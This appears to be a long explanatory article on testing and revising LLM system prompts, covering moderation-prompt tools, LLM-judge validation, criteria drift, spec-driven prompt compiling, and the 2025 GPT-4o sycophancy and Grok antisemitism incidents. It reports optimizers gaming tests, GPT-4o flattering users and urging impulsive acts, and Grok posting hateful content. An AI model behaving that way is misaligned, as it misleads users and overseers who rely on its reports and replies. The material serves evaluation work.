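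The simulation first measured how often generated inputs exposed real failures, meaning cases where the moderation model's verdict differed from the artificial moderator's. The rate was 63.5% when the tool generated hard cases, 49.7% when a model was asked for adversarial inputs, and 3.1% when it was asked for typical user comments. At the 3.1% rate, an author who reads ten comments has a 73% chance of seeing no failures, which explains why quick impressions are so often reassuring.

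Lee and Kahng also found that 91.7% of their tool's inputs and 67.7% of the adversarial method's were failures for at least one of the four moderators. They take this as a sign that the inputs lie in grey areas where reasonable policies differ. The model gives one verdict per comment, so whenever two moderators disagree, it must be wrong for one of them. But an input also counts if all four agree and the model is wrong, so 91.7% is an upper limit on the share of disputed cases.

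The next experiment tested the revised prompts on comments that had not been used to revise them. Lee and Kahng took 20 real comments for each of two settings, a student forum and a restaurant review site. The starting prompt matched the artificial moderators on 40.3% of the comments. One revision with the full procedure raised this to 50.2%, while a simpler version, which revised the prompt without a reason or neighbouring cases, raised it to 42.8%. The reason and the neighbouring cases together account for most of the gain, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes alone because the simpler version lacked both.

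Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 51.7% after the first of eight revision cycles, then more slowly to a peak of 59.1% after the seventh, and was 58.8% after the eighth. Lee and Kahng suggest that the early cycles fixed the straightforward problems and left errors near subtle boundaries. The low accuracy is a bigger concern than the plateau. Each comment is either acceptable or problematic, so random guessing would score 50%, and the starting prompt did worse than that. Reversing all of that prompt's verdicts would have scored 59.2%, slightly above the peak reached through revision.

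Nobody would moderate a forum that way, but the comparison shows how far the final prompts still were from the policies they were meant to express. Some of the remaining error may not come from the prompts, since the model under test was small and fast, and mistakes in sorting comments into categories would give the artificial moderators some wrong verdicts to begin with. The simulation is decent evidence that reasons and neighbours make a revision generalise better, but it does little to show that the method produces a prompt fit to deploy.

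### Sixteen students, ten minutes each

For the user study, Lee and Kahng recruited 16 people through university mailing lists in South Korea. All used AI chat services often and had taken a course in AI or had similar experience. Each wrote two moderation prompts, one with the full tool and one with a baseline, and had up to ten minutes for each. One prompt was for a campus forum and the other for restaurant reviews, and the order and pairing of tools and topics varied between participants. The prompts were meant to allow criticism and filter out personal attacks, slurs and serious unproven allegations, but participants could decide where the boundaries lay.

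The baseline had the same prompt editor and test table but no generated cases, neighbourhood probing or suggested revisions. Both versions started with the same three test cases.

| Measure | Baseline | Full tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the final test set (mean) | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Share of added cases that exposed a failure | 26.7% | 51.9% |
| Prompt versions saved (mean) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Words in the final prompt (mean) | 81 | 111 |
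| Final prompts containing concrete examples | 2 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Agreement with the participant's own labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Participants saved about as many versions either way, but with the full tool they tested each version on more and harder cases. Their prompts contained about the same number of policy statements, 3.3 against 3.0. The extra words went mainly into exceptions and examples, which a model needs when a rule is easy to misapply.

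The last row is the main result. After finishing each prompt, participants labelled 20 held-out comments, eight borderline and 12 clear, as acceptable or problematic. Lee and Kahng compared those labels with the model's verdicts under the participant's prompt. F1 measures agreement with a focus on one of the two labels, called the positive class. If that class is "problematic", precision is the share of comments flagged by the model that the participant also flagged, and recall is the share of comments flagged by the participant that the model also flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of comments both flagged, FP the number only the model flagged, and FN the number only the participant flagged.

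Lee and Kahng do not state which label they treated as positive, and the choice can change F1 a lot. Suppose a participant flags seven of the 20 comments, and the model flags six, including four of those seven. F1 is 8/13 (0.62) if "problematic" is the positive class and 22/27 (0.81) if "acceptable" is. The comparison between the two tools is still valid if both scores use the same class, but a reader can't tell from 0.69 alone how many bad comments would get through.

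The difference of 0.13 has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.24, so the benefit could be large or close to zero. The conditions also limit what the result means, because the participants were students with ten minutes and no real forum to run. Given an afternoon, someone using the baseline might have thought of many of the same cases, or might have got bored and stopped.

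The baseline also had no AI help, while the full tool helped with finding cases, giving reasons, probing neighbouring cases and rewriting the prompt. Any one of these could have produced the gain. A button that rewrites the prompt on request might have done as well without a test set. A study with that button in the baseline would test much better whether growing a test set is worthwhile.

Another problem is that participants labelled the held-out comments after they had finished their prompts. Those using the full tool had just judged about a dozen difficult cases and read suggested reasons for their own verdicts. That practice may have helped them write prompts that expressed their standards, but it may also have moved their standards towards the model's. Either would raise F1, but a moderator wants only the first. Asking participants to label a few of the comments before they wrote their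 prompts would have helped to separate the two effects.

Thirteen of the 16 participants agreed or strongly agreed that the full tool helped them adapt the system to their criteria, compared with four for the baseline. One complained that the generated cases were too alike. Another wanted to hide stored cases whose replies never changed, which would do no harm as long as the tool kept running them.

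### Checking a model judge against people

A test set that grows with every cycle soon produces more replies than people want to read, so Lee and Kahng's last step uses a model judge to label the new ones. The judge receives the cases that the prompt's author has already labelled, as examples of the author's policy. The paper doesn't report how often the judge agreed with participants. One participant found the judge's verdicts often correct but occasionally confused, and worried that some users would stop thinking for themselves.

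The way to check a judge is to have people grade a sample of the same replies and compare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good replies that the judge passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of bad replies that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the pass rate the judge reports will on average be

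p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half the replies are good, it will pass 60% of them (45 points from good replies and 15 from bad ones). If 90% are good, it will pass 84%. The judge flatters a poor prompt and undersells a good one, and a true improvement of 40 points looks like 24. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

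The correction is only as accurate as the two rates, which have to be measured on replies graded by people. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 graded replies, half good and half bad, give an interval less than ten points wide. But the judge in that example passes 30% of replies, which, with these error rates, means that none is actually good. For a prompt with a true pass rate of 50% or 90%, the same variance formula gives about nine points either side of the estimate, even with unlimited test cases. Narrowing that to five points either side would take roughly 640 graded replies. An author with 14 test cases is better off reading the replies.

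Overall agreement with people is a poor substitute for measuring separately how often a judge passes good replies and how often it catches bad ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs. Most passed over 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 80% of replies are good, a judge with those rates agrees with people about 82% of the time, while a judge that passes everything agrees 80% of the time. Such a judge is close to useless for prompt testing, which is meant to find the bad replies. If the true pass rate rose from 80% to 90%, the reported rate would rise by about two points.

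Judges also err at different rates on different systems' replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that the same judge could barely tell right from wrong answers for one model but did noticeably better for the other. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates made the better model appear worse, with high confidence. Fiedler compared models, not prompts, but a prompt edit could cause the same problem. If a new line makes replies sound more careful, the judge may start passing wrong answers that it used to catch. The graded sample should therefore include replies from both the old and new prompts.

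Using several judges doesn't remove the need for people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges from three companies the same grading instructions and had one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify the clauses the judges disagreed on most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another noticeably more, but their agreement with expert graders did not detectably change. The clarification had apparently led the judges to a shared reading of the instructions that differed from the experts'.

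A judge that has passed its check can fail it after the underlying model is updated. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) scored research proposals with successive versions of three open models. After one minor update, a Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of its top 30% changed. The new version still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. A team that uses a judge through a company's API should rerun its graded sample whenever the model changes.

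The judge also has to follow changes in policy, but an author can't assume that editing its instructions will change its verdicts to match. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and replies fixed and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion, so a judge following the criterion should have reversed its verdict. The judge did so in 16.8% of pairs with replies from Gemma and 32.2% with replies from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

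All these checks treat human grades as the correct answer. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that does the same. It writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some in code and some as instructions for a model judge, and keeps those that best match a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. When the researchers watched people use it, they found that the grades were less fixed than the design assumed.

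### Criteria drift

Nine practitioners used EvalGen to build checks for a prompt that picks out up to three well-known names from a tweet and describes each in a sentence. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of them by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and observed two forms of it.

Participants sometimes met a new kind of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it. At other times, they reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, the prompt said not to extract hashtags, but some participants saw outputs that listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". They had to decide whether the rule was about the symbol or the name. Two of them reached different conclusions, and a third said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

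Two participants also loosened a criterion. At first they failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

The hashtag question was a real gap in the policy, which the output exposed. The proper-noun change looks more like giving up. The original rule may have been too strict for its purpose, but the model's repeated failures to follow it seem to have prompted the change. Beck's warning against copying a program's output into its test applies here. An author who relaxes a criterion should be able to give a reason that makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the model's replies.

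Criteria drift is a serious objection to fixing a test set in advance. If the author's idea of an acceptable reply depends partly on replies nobody has seen yet, the first version of the tests will be incomplete. Each new prompt or model can produce new kinds of reply that raise new questions. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more grading time would settle the criteria, and compare the grader to a court, which never finishes working out its standards because new cases keep arriving.

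The objection applies most to tests of tone, relevance and the boundaries of a policy, which is where authors most want a model judge. Nobody needs to see 20 replies to decide that a refund policy must state the right number of days. The objection also isn't a reason to delay collecting messages, since the message about credit scores is useful whatever the author later decides about the right answer.

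In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria for a model's answers before seeing any, then revised them after reading three. They kept adding criteria at about the same rate. Some additions were clearly valuable. When an answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a criterion excluding them. Other additions only described features of the answers. Experts who had begun with nutritional thresholds or teaching methods started asking for bullet points and encouragement after seeing answers that contained them.

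The paper discusses whether this is drift or overfitting to the answers shown. It is probably some of each, and the method may offer a way to tell them apart. Before reading any replies, an author can write down the criteria that come from knowledge of the subject, then mark any added later. Testing on new messages should reveal fairly quickly whether a later criterion matters only for the three replies that prompted it.

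People are also inconsistent when their criteria haven't changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, with one idea secretly repeated. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings of that idea was 0.59; it would have been 1 if everyone had repeated their score. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise.

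Zhang and colleagues describe this as drift, but their results fit ordinary inconsistency at least as well. The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, and researchers did not detectably change how much weight they gave to qualities such as clarity and originality. The warning for prompt authors is the same either way. After the first round, the team tuned an automatic selector to the researchers' ratings, and the ideas it chose for the second round scored 0.29 points higher. This apparent gain disappeared when compared with the larger rise for the unchanged idea.

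Lee and Kahng's tool deals with part of this problem. Authors discover criteria by labelling, as Shankar and colleagues say they must, and the reasons they give record what they had decided at the time. But none of the five steps has authors review earlier labels after they change their minds. They can change a label at any time, but if they forget, the old label stays in the test set and is also given to the judge as an example. If a moderator came to accept mild swearing in the fourth cycle but left the earlier labels alone, the judge would still receive examples from the first three cycles that reject it.

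When a criterion changes, the remedy is to find the stored cases it affects, relabel the replies from both the old and new prompts, and only then compare the pass rates. Otherwise an author who has become stricter can mistake a better prompt for a regression. Mixing a few old replies into each grading session, without identifying them, would also show how much of any change comes from the grader. The held-out cases need the same relabelling, preferably by someone who isn't revising the prompt.

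## Generating tests from a specification and revising the prompt until they pass

The participants in Lee and Kahng's study worked out their policies by judging one comment at a time. A company whose chatbot can cancel orders usually has some of its policy in writing already, and can derive tests from it. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) uses one AI agent to turn a written specification into tests and another to edit the system prompt until the tests pass. Rehan calls this compiling, with the specification as the source code and the prompt as the finished program.

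### The specification and the agents

The specification is a structured text file. It lists the tools the chatbot can use, such as one that checks a customer's identity and one that cancels an order, along with how each can fail and the sequence in which they must run. It ranks the policies, putting the protection of personal data above being helpful. A decision tree sets out the conditions to check and the action each outcome requires. The file also gives sample cases for vague terms such as "destructive" and lists faults that the tests should catch.

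Three coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) share the work. TestSmith writes the tests, PromptSmith edits the prompt, and MutationSmith makes faulty copies of the finished prompt to check whether the tests detect the faults.

TestSmith may write a test only if it can cite the specification clause that requires the behaviour. For each endpoint of the decision tree, it writes a basic test, then rewordings that should lead to the same action, then pairs of inputs that differ in one condition and should lead to different actions. It also writes the data that mock tools return during the tests. Some of that data includes a made-up social security number that appears nowhere else, so a reply containing it proves a leak.

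Code can check the results without a model judge because the chatbot must end every turn by filling in a form with its decision and its message to the user, and the test software records each tool call. For example, a few lines of code can check whether the chatbot verified the customer before it cancelled the order. This avoids having to check a model judge's verdicts against people's, but it leaves the wording of the message largely unchecked, so a chatbot that follows the policy but is rude could still pass.

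### The revision loop

PromptSmith begins with a draft prompt and runs the visible tests, the ones it has access to. It sorts the failures by probable cause. For example, the chatbot might skip the identity check in six tests and call tools in the wrong order in two. PromptSmith makes the smallest edit that should fix the largest group, then runs the tests again. It stops when every visible test passes or after six rounds.

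If fewer than ten tests fail, PromptSmith reruns only those, for up to eight attempts, before going back to the full set. This takes seconds instead of minutes, but if an edit breaks a test that used to pass, PromptSmith doesn't detect the failure until the next full run.

PromptSmith can also edit the tool descriptions, which the model reads alongside the system prompt. In one of Rehan's examples, the description of the identity tool was originally "Verify user identity." PromptSmith rewrites it to specify when to call the tool (before any cancellation or change of address), which details to ask for, and what to do if the check fails.

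Sorting failures by cause is probably worth the effort. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA, a prompt optimizer that reads records of the model's work, to improve a research agent's citations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's score on held-out topics rose by 0.075 when GEPA received separate feedback on broken links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims, but fell by 0.021 when it received a single combined score. Each figure averages only two runs, so the sizes are rough.

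### Passing the tests without the intended behaviour

PromptSmith's goal is to make the visible tests pass, and there are easier ways to do that than teaching the chatbot the policy. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) calls this prompt hacking and gives an example from the prompt optimizer TextGrad, which changed a prompt's requirement from at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. A reply of 65 sentences always meets the original requirement, so the pass rate goes up, but the model can no longer write 80 sentences when the subject needs them.

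A model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for such tricks, and 37% of those from PrefPO, Singhal and colleagues' optimizer. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimized prompts, so the comparison between TextGrad and PrefPO is more trustworthy than either figure. Instructing PrefPO to make minimal changes lowered its rate to 31%, but with 148 prompts that difference could be due to chance, and fewer of the resulting prompts passed all their runs. PromptSmith's rule of making the smallest edit is therefore weak protection on its own.

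In the citation study, GEPA copied training questions and their answers into the prompt until they made up nearly half of the winning version. That version gained 0.202 on the 24 questions used to choose it but only 0.079 on held-out topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the larger gain to picking the best of several prompts on a small set with a noisy judge. They also checked the questions GEPA had copied and found a gain of only 0.090, which suggests that the copied answers weren't the main cause. The agent already answered about 92% of those questions correctly, and most of the score depended on citations. A gap between visible and held-out results is therefore a reason to read the prompt, but it doesn't prove that the optimizer gamed the tests.

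### Three safeguards applied to one rule

Rehan's customer-support chatbot has to verify a customer's identity before it cancels an order. If the check fails, the chatbot must refuse and offer to open a support ticket. The messages below are invented.

| Test | Customer's message | Identity tool returns | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | "Cancel order 4417, please. My ZIP code is 60614 and my last four digits are 0921." | Not verified | Call the identity tool, do not cancel |
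| Held-out rewording | "I don't want those boots any more. Stop them before they ship. 60614, 0921." | Not verified | Call the identity tool, do not cancel |
| Held-out opposite case | Same as the visible test | Verified | Call the identity tool, then ask the customer to confirm |

A prompt that requires an identity check whenever the message contains the word "cancel" would pass the visible test but could fail the reworded one. A prompt that forbids all cancellations but still requires the check could pass both, but would fail the opposite case because the model would never ask the customer to confirm.

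*Held-out tests.* TestSmith sets aside 30 to 60% of the tests, mostly rewordings, opposite cases and values at a limit. PromptSmith works in a separate software container without the held-out files, and it cannot change the visible ones. This strictness is justified, since *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports 95.3% accuracy for another optimizer when it received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. For chatbots in real use, Rehan recommends moving any held-out test that fails into the visible set and revising the prompt again. This makes good use of the failure, but the moved test can no longer measure whether a fix generalises, so the author has to keep writing new held-out tests.

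*Mutation tests.* These test the tests. MutationSmith takes the finished prompt and a fault from the specification's list, such as skipping identity checks, and rewrites the prompt as a careless developer might. It could add the line "Customers who give an order number are already verified." A separate probe confirms that the faulty prompt, called a mutant, really changes what the chatbot does. If five attempts produce no change, the software drops the mutant. It then runs the visible tests on each remaining mutant and calculates

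mutation score = mutants that fail at least one visible test / mutants that passed the probe.

The customer in the visible test gives an order number, so the mutated chatbot skips the identity check and the test catches it. If no customer in the visible tests gave an order number, the mutant would survive, and the author would know which test to add. This happened with the first version of Rehan's incident-response chatbot, when the tests caught six of seven mutants but missed one that skipped looking up the official instructions for an incident.

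First versions averaged a mutation score of 96% and revised versions 100%. Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because each specification lists only five to seven faults, most of them as blatant as leaking personal data on request, and TestSmith reads the specification that contains the list. Random variation can also raise the score. If 47 visible tests each fail by chance once in a hundred runs, at least one will fail in 38% of runs of the full set, and that failure will count as catching a mutant it has nothing to do with. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also proposes mutation tests for agents' prompts, but it bases verdicts on repeated runs and adds a third verdict, inconclusive, for when there are too few runs to decide.

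Narrower faults are much harder to catch. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write tests for 165 ordinary programs from detailed specifications. The programs had an average of 74 mutants each, and each mutant was designed to break a single requirement. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of them. The agents seem to have understood the specifications, because the best programs they wrote from them passed about 93% of the reference tests, but their own tests often left out the combination of inputs that would have exposed a fault.

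Rehan then changed two or three things in each specification. The support chatbot, for example, gained a tool for flagging abusive customers. PromptSmith started from the first version's prompt and was given only tests for the new specification. The software then ran the old tests for behaviour that should not have changed, and counted the share that still passed. Hiding the old tests during revision gives an unbiased measure of how often revisions cause regressions. A developer who wants to release the prompt should also run the old tests during revision and fix whatever fails, as Beck requires.

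Old behaviour can break even if the instruction for it stays in the prompt. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimizers on prompts that required citations and no text outside a JSON object. The optimizers' score counted only correct answers. On one set of multi-step questions, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points while violations of the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 points.

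Nearly all the new violations came from truncated replies. The optimized prompts led the model to write its reasoning before the JSON, and many replies hit a 200-token limit before reaching an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens eliminated the citation problem, but 26 to 62% of replies, depending on the optimizer, still opened with reasoning that the prompt forbade. The new prompts kept the key phrase of each requirement in 61 of 63 cases, so someone who only proofread them could easily have missed the problem.

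### Results

Rehan tried the procedure 24 times, making three attempts at the first version and three at the revised version of each of four chatbots. An attempt succeeded if the prompt passed every visible test.

| Chatbot | First versions that succeeded | Held-out pass rate, first | Revised versions that succeeded | Held-out pass rate, revised | Old behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
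| Customer support | 3 of 3 | 98% | 2 of 3 | 63% | 94% |
| Data analysis | 3 of 3 | 97% | 2 of 3 | 88% | 99% |
| Incident response | 2 of 3 | 95% | 2 of 3 | 80% | 97% |
| Expense approval | 3 of 3 | 99% | 1 of 3 | 82% | 100% |
| All | 11 of 12 | 97% | 7 of 12 | 78% | 97% |

The first versions did well. In the revised versions, five of 12 attempts failed, and the prompts from the other seven still failed about a fifth of the held-out tests. The percentages leave out the failed attempts, so a developer can expect them only when the procedure works.

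The reported costs also exclude failed attempts. A version typically took 30 to 60 minutes and cost two to three dollars, and revised versions averaged $2.81. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each successful revision cost about $4.80 counting failures, which is still cheap compared with a day of a developer's time.

The 63% for the support chatbot is the average of two prompts, which scored about 51% and 74%. Rehan calls the results usable and points out that even the worst prompt passed a majority of its held-out tests, but few companies would consider that enough to let a chatbot cancel orders.

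It is odd, though, that the same chatbot kept 94% of its old behaviour. The revision kept all the old rules, so if the revised prompts still handled identity checks and cancellations correctly, they should also have passed many of the new held-out tests. Perhaps some of those tests were wrong. The main addition was the rule about abusive customers, and Rehan notes that TestSmith avoids writing truly hostile or profane messages, even when a test needs them. As a result, a test might require the chatbot to flag a customer who is only mildly annoyed, and a good prompt would fail it. This is a guess, because Rehan doesn't break the failures down by rule, but the procedure has no step in which anyone checks the held-out tests. Egashira and colleagues could check theirs against working programs, and about 12% of the tests their agents wrote failed on the correct program.

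### When fixing one test breaks another

In the four failed attempts with recoverable logs, the prompt failed only one or two visible tests. Rehan found that this often happened because an edit that fixed test A broke test B, and the edit that fixed B broke A again.

Sometimes two tests conflict, and no prompt can pass both. For instance, the data-analysis chatbot has to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Rehan warns that without sample cases in the specification, TestSmith may write one test that requires a clarifying question when a user asks for the "top customers" and another that requires a direct answer. Whether PromptSmith then tells the chatbot to ask more often or less often, one of the tests will fail. The conflict arises because the specification doesn't say whether "top" means the customers who spend the most or those who order most often, or whether the chatbot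 may choose.

The pattern can also arise from compatible tests if PromptSmith keeps switching between two blunt rules, like the author in the invented example who first banned all questions. To check whether the tests are compatible, a person can read both alongside the specification and try to work out the right answer for each. If the specification gives no answer, rewording the prompt won't help.

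Rehan attributes two of the five failed revisions to conflicting tests and three to running out of rounds, and suspects that more rounds or human clarification would have fixed them. Human clarification is a much better remedy. When a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, two contradictory tests can both pass by luck, and allowing more rounds makes that more likely. Rehan also suggests letting PromptSmith refer a conflict to a fresh copy of TestSmith, which would see the specification and a summary of the failures. That would end the deadlock, but the model would then be making a policy decision that the company should make.

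### What the trial leaves open

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role, including the chatbot, so a misreading shared by all the roles would go unnoticed. Suppose the company wants an identity check before the chatbot reads out a delivery address, but the model takes the rule to cover only changes to the account. TestSmith would write both the visible and held-out tests based on the narrow reading, PromptSmith would revise the prompt to pass the visible ones, and the held-out pass rate would be high. Having another developer's model write the held-out tests would be an inexpensive way to check for shared misreadings.

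Rehan did not run an ablation of the safeguards, so the trial can't show how much each one contributes. The trial also did not compare PromptSmith with other prompt optimizers. Rehan says DSPy, the closest competitor, was left out because it starts from code and fixed datasets, which makes a fair comparison hard to arrange. A simpler comparison would use the specification itself as the system prompt. The starting prompts passed between 0% and 90% of the visible tests. Rehan reports that revision improved even the good ones, but a developer with a clear specification would want to know by how much.

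Some requirements do not suit this kind of test, and Rehan gives empathy as an example. If a test checked for the words "I'm sorry", PromptSmith would soon produce a chatbot that apologises in every message.

### Extracting rules from an existing prompt

Many developers have a prompt but no specification. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that derives a specification from the prompt. A language model reads the prompt and writes down what counts as a valid input and which rules every output must obey. For example, one prompt takes a sentence and a word from it and returns a tag for the word's part of speech. One rule for this prompt is that the output must contain only the tag.

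The tool then writes the opposite of each rule, for example that the output must contain the tag and its full name. It generates test inputs for both the rules and their opposites, because an input meant to cause the wrong behaviour is more likely to expose a weakness. One such input is a question about the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb and might lead the model to return two tags. Across 22 prompts and four models, the tool's tests led to more rule-breaking outputs on average than tests from a model simply asked to write good ones, and the tests based on opposites led to the most.

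A model judge decides whether an output breaks the rules. It is given the prompt and the output but not the input, so it can check compliance but not correctness, and a model that labelled every word a noun would pass. PromptPex also does not cover multi-turn conversations, and its rules do not specify how the output should depend on the input. It could not express the rule about cancellations, where the right action depends on what the identity tool has just returned.

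The list of rules may be more useful to a prompt author than the tests. On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. Some of the others were guesses about points the author had left open. For example, a prompt for sorting news articles did not specify whether an article could belong to two categories or whether to add an explanation, so the model made up rules for both. An author who reads the list can settle such questions quickly. In Rehan's procedure, such gaps may show up only after several rounds of contradictory test results.

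PromptPex bases its tests only on the prompt, so they can't detect errors in the prompt itself. If the author types 30 days for a refund period that should be 14, the tests will treat 30 as correct. They are still useful for checking whether a new model follows the old prompt. In August 2025, GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025) announced a command based on PromptPex in the company's own testing tool.

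### Requirements nobody wrote down

Suppose a woman writes to cancel an order placed by her father, who died last week. She doesn't have his details, so she fails the identity check, and the chatbot refuses and offers to open a ticket, as the specification requires. The company's managers would probably be embarrassed by the reply, because they would have wanted a rule for bereaved relatives if anyone had thought of one.

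Neither method can find that omission. TestSmith isn't allowed to write a test without a clause to support it, and PromptPex takes its rules from the prompt. Held-out tests and MutationSmith don't help, because the tests and MutationSmith's list of faults both come from the same specification. Someone has to read the reply and object to it, as the participants in Lee and Kahng's study did with their generated comments. Once the company has decided what it wants and added a clause, TestSmith can write the tests.

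## Emergency prompt edits in 2025: GPT-4o and Grok

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each discovered a gap in their tests in 2025 because the public objected to their chatbots' replies. An OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a change at xAI led its chatbot Grok to post antisemitic messages on the social network X. Both companies edited their system prompts as a quick fix.

### The flattering GPT-4o

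OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

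The fault came from a training update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Reward signals score the model's practice replies during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. Users sometimes favor agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

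Before the release, OpenAI ran fixed test sets for skills such as maths and coding, and for personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. Its safety checks focused mostly on malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version liked it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily.

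None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A simple version would give the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check that its assessments match. The A/B test was worse than no test for this purpose, because it counted flattery as an improvement. Some of its data came from the same kind of thumbs ratings as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal that those ratings were misleading.

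OpenAI says that a few expert testers felt the model was slightly off but that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI went ahead because users in the trial liked the model.

### A prompt edit before the rollback

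By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, using copies that an outsider had extracted. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user and included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one replaced these instructions with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

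OpenAI confirmed that the old line about the user's vibe was not the cause, although one of its employees, Aidan McLaughlin, had at first blamed the original system message for "unintended behavior effects". Willison added a correction after OpenAI's confirmation. Other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

OpenAI published no measurements of how much the edit helped. Testing the April model and its predecessor under both prompts would have shown how much of the flattery came from training and how much the new prompt removed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on its next default model, says system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than further training.

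The rollback also only partly fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. A test that only compares a new model with its predecessor will catch regressions but miss a fault that both models share.

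### Eleven old instructions in Grok's prompt

People on X call up Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X* reports that Musk announced a significant improvement to Grok on 4 July 2025. xAI updated Grok's published prompt that weekend, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, though Fortune (2025) quotes a programmer who dates the update to Monday 7 July.

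At about 11 PM Pacific time that Monday, xAI changed code that prepares the bot's input and accidentally added eleven discarded instructions. A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces them all in a copy of xAI's statement. Several were harmless, such as to reply in the language of the post and leave out links. Others told Grok to be "maximally based" (internet slang for boldly saying what one thinks) and extremely sceptical of mainstream authority.

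The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and gave itself a Nazi-themed nickname. xAI noticed the problem in the morning and switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 PM, just over 16 hours after the code change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the apology and explanation that xAI posted late on Friday 11 July.

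xAI says it found the responsible lines through ablations and other experiments, and it names three. The examples in this table are invented.

| Line xAI blamed | With an ordinary post | With a hostile post |
|---|---|---|
| "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | Grok says plainly that a celebrity's diet doesn't work | Grok tells a racist joke on request, because refusing would seem timid |
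| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." | Grok answers a cheerful football question cheerfully | Grok answers a hateful post in a hateful tone |
| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" | Grok adds a friendly remark to a holiday photo | Grok adds a new insult to a thread full of them |

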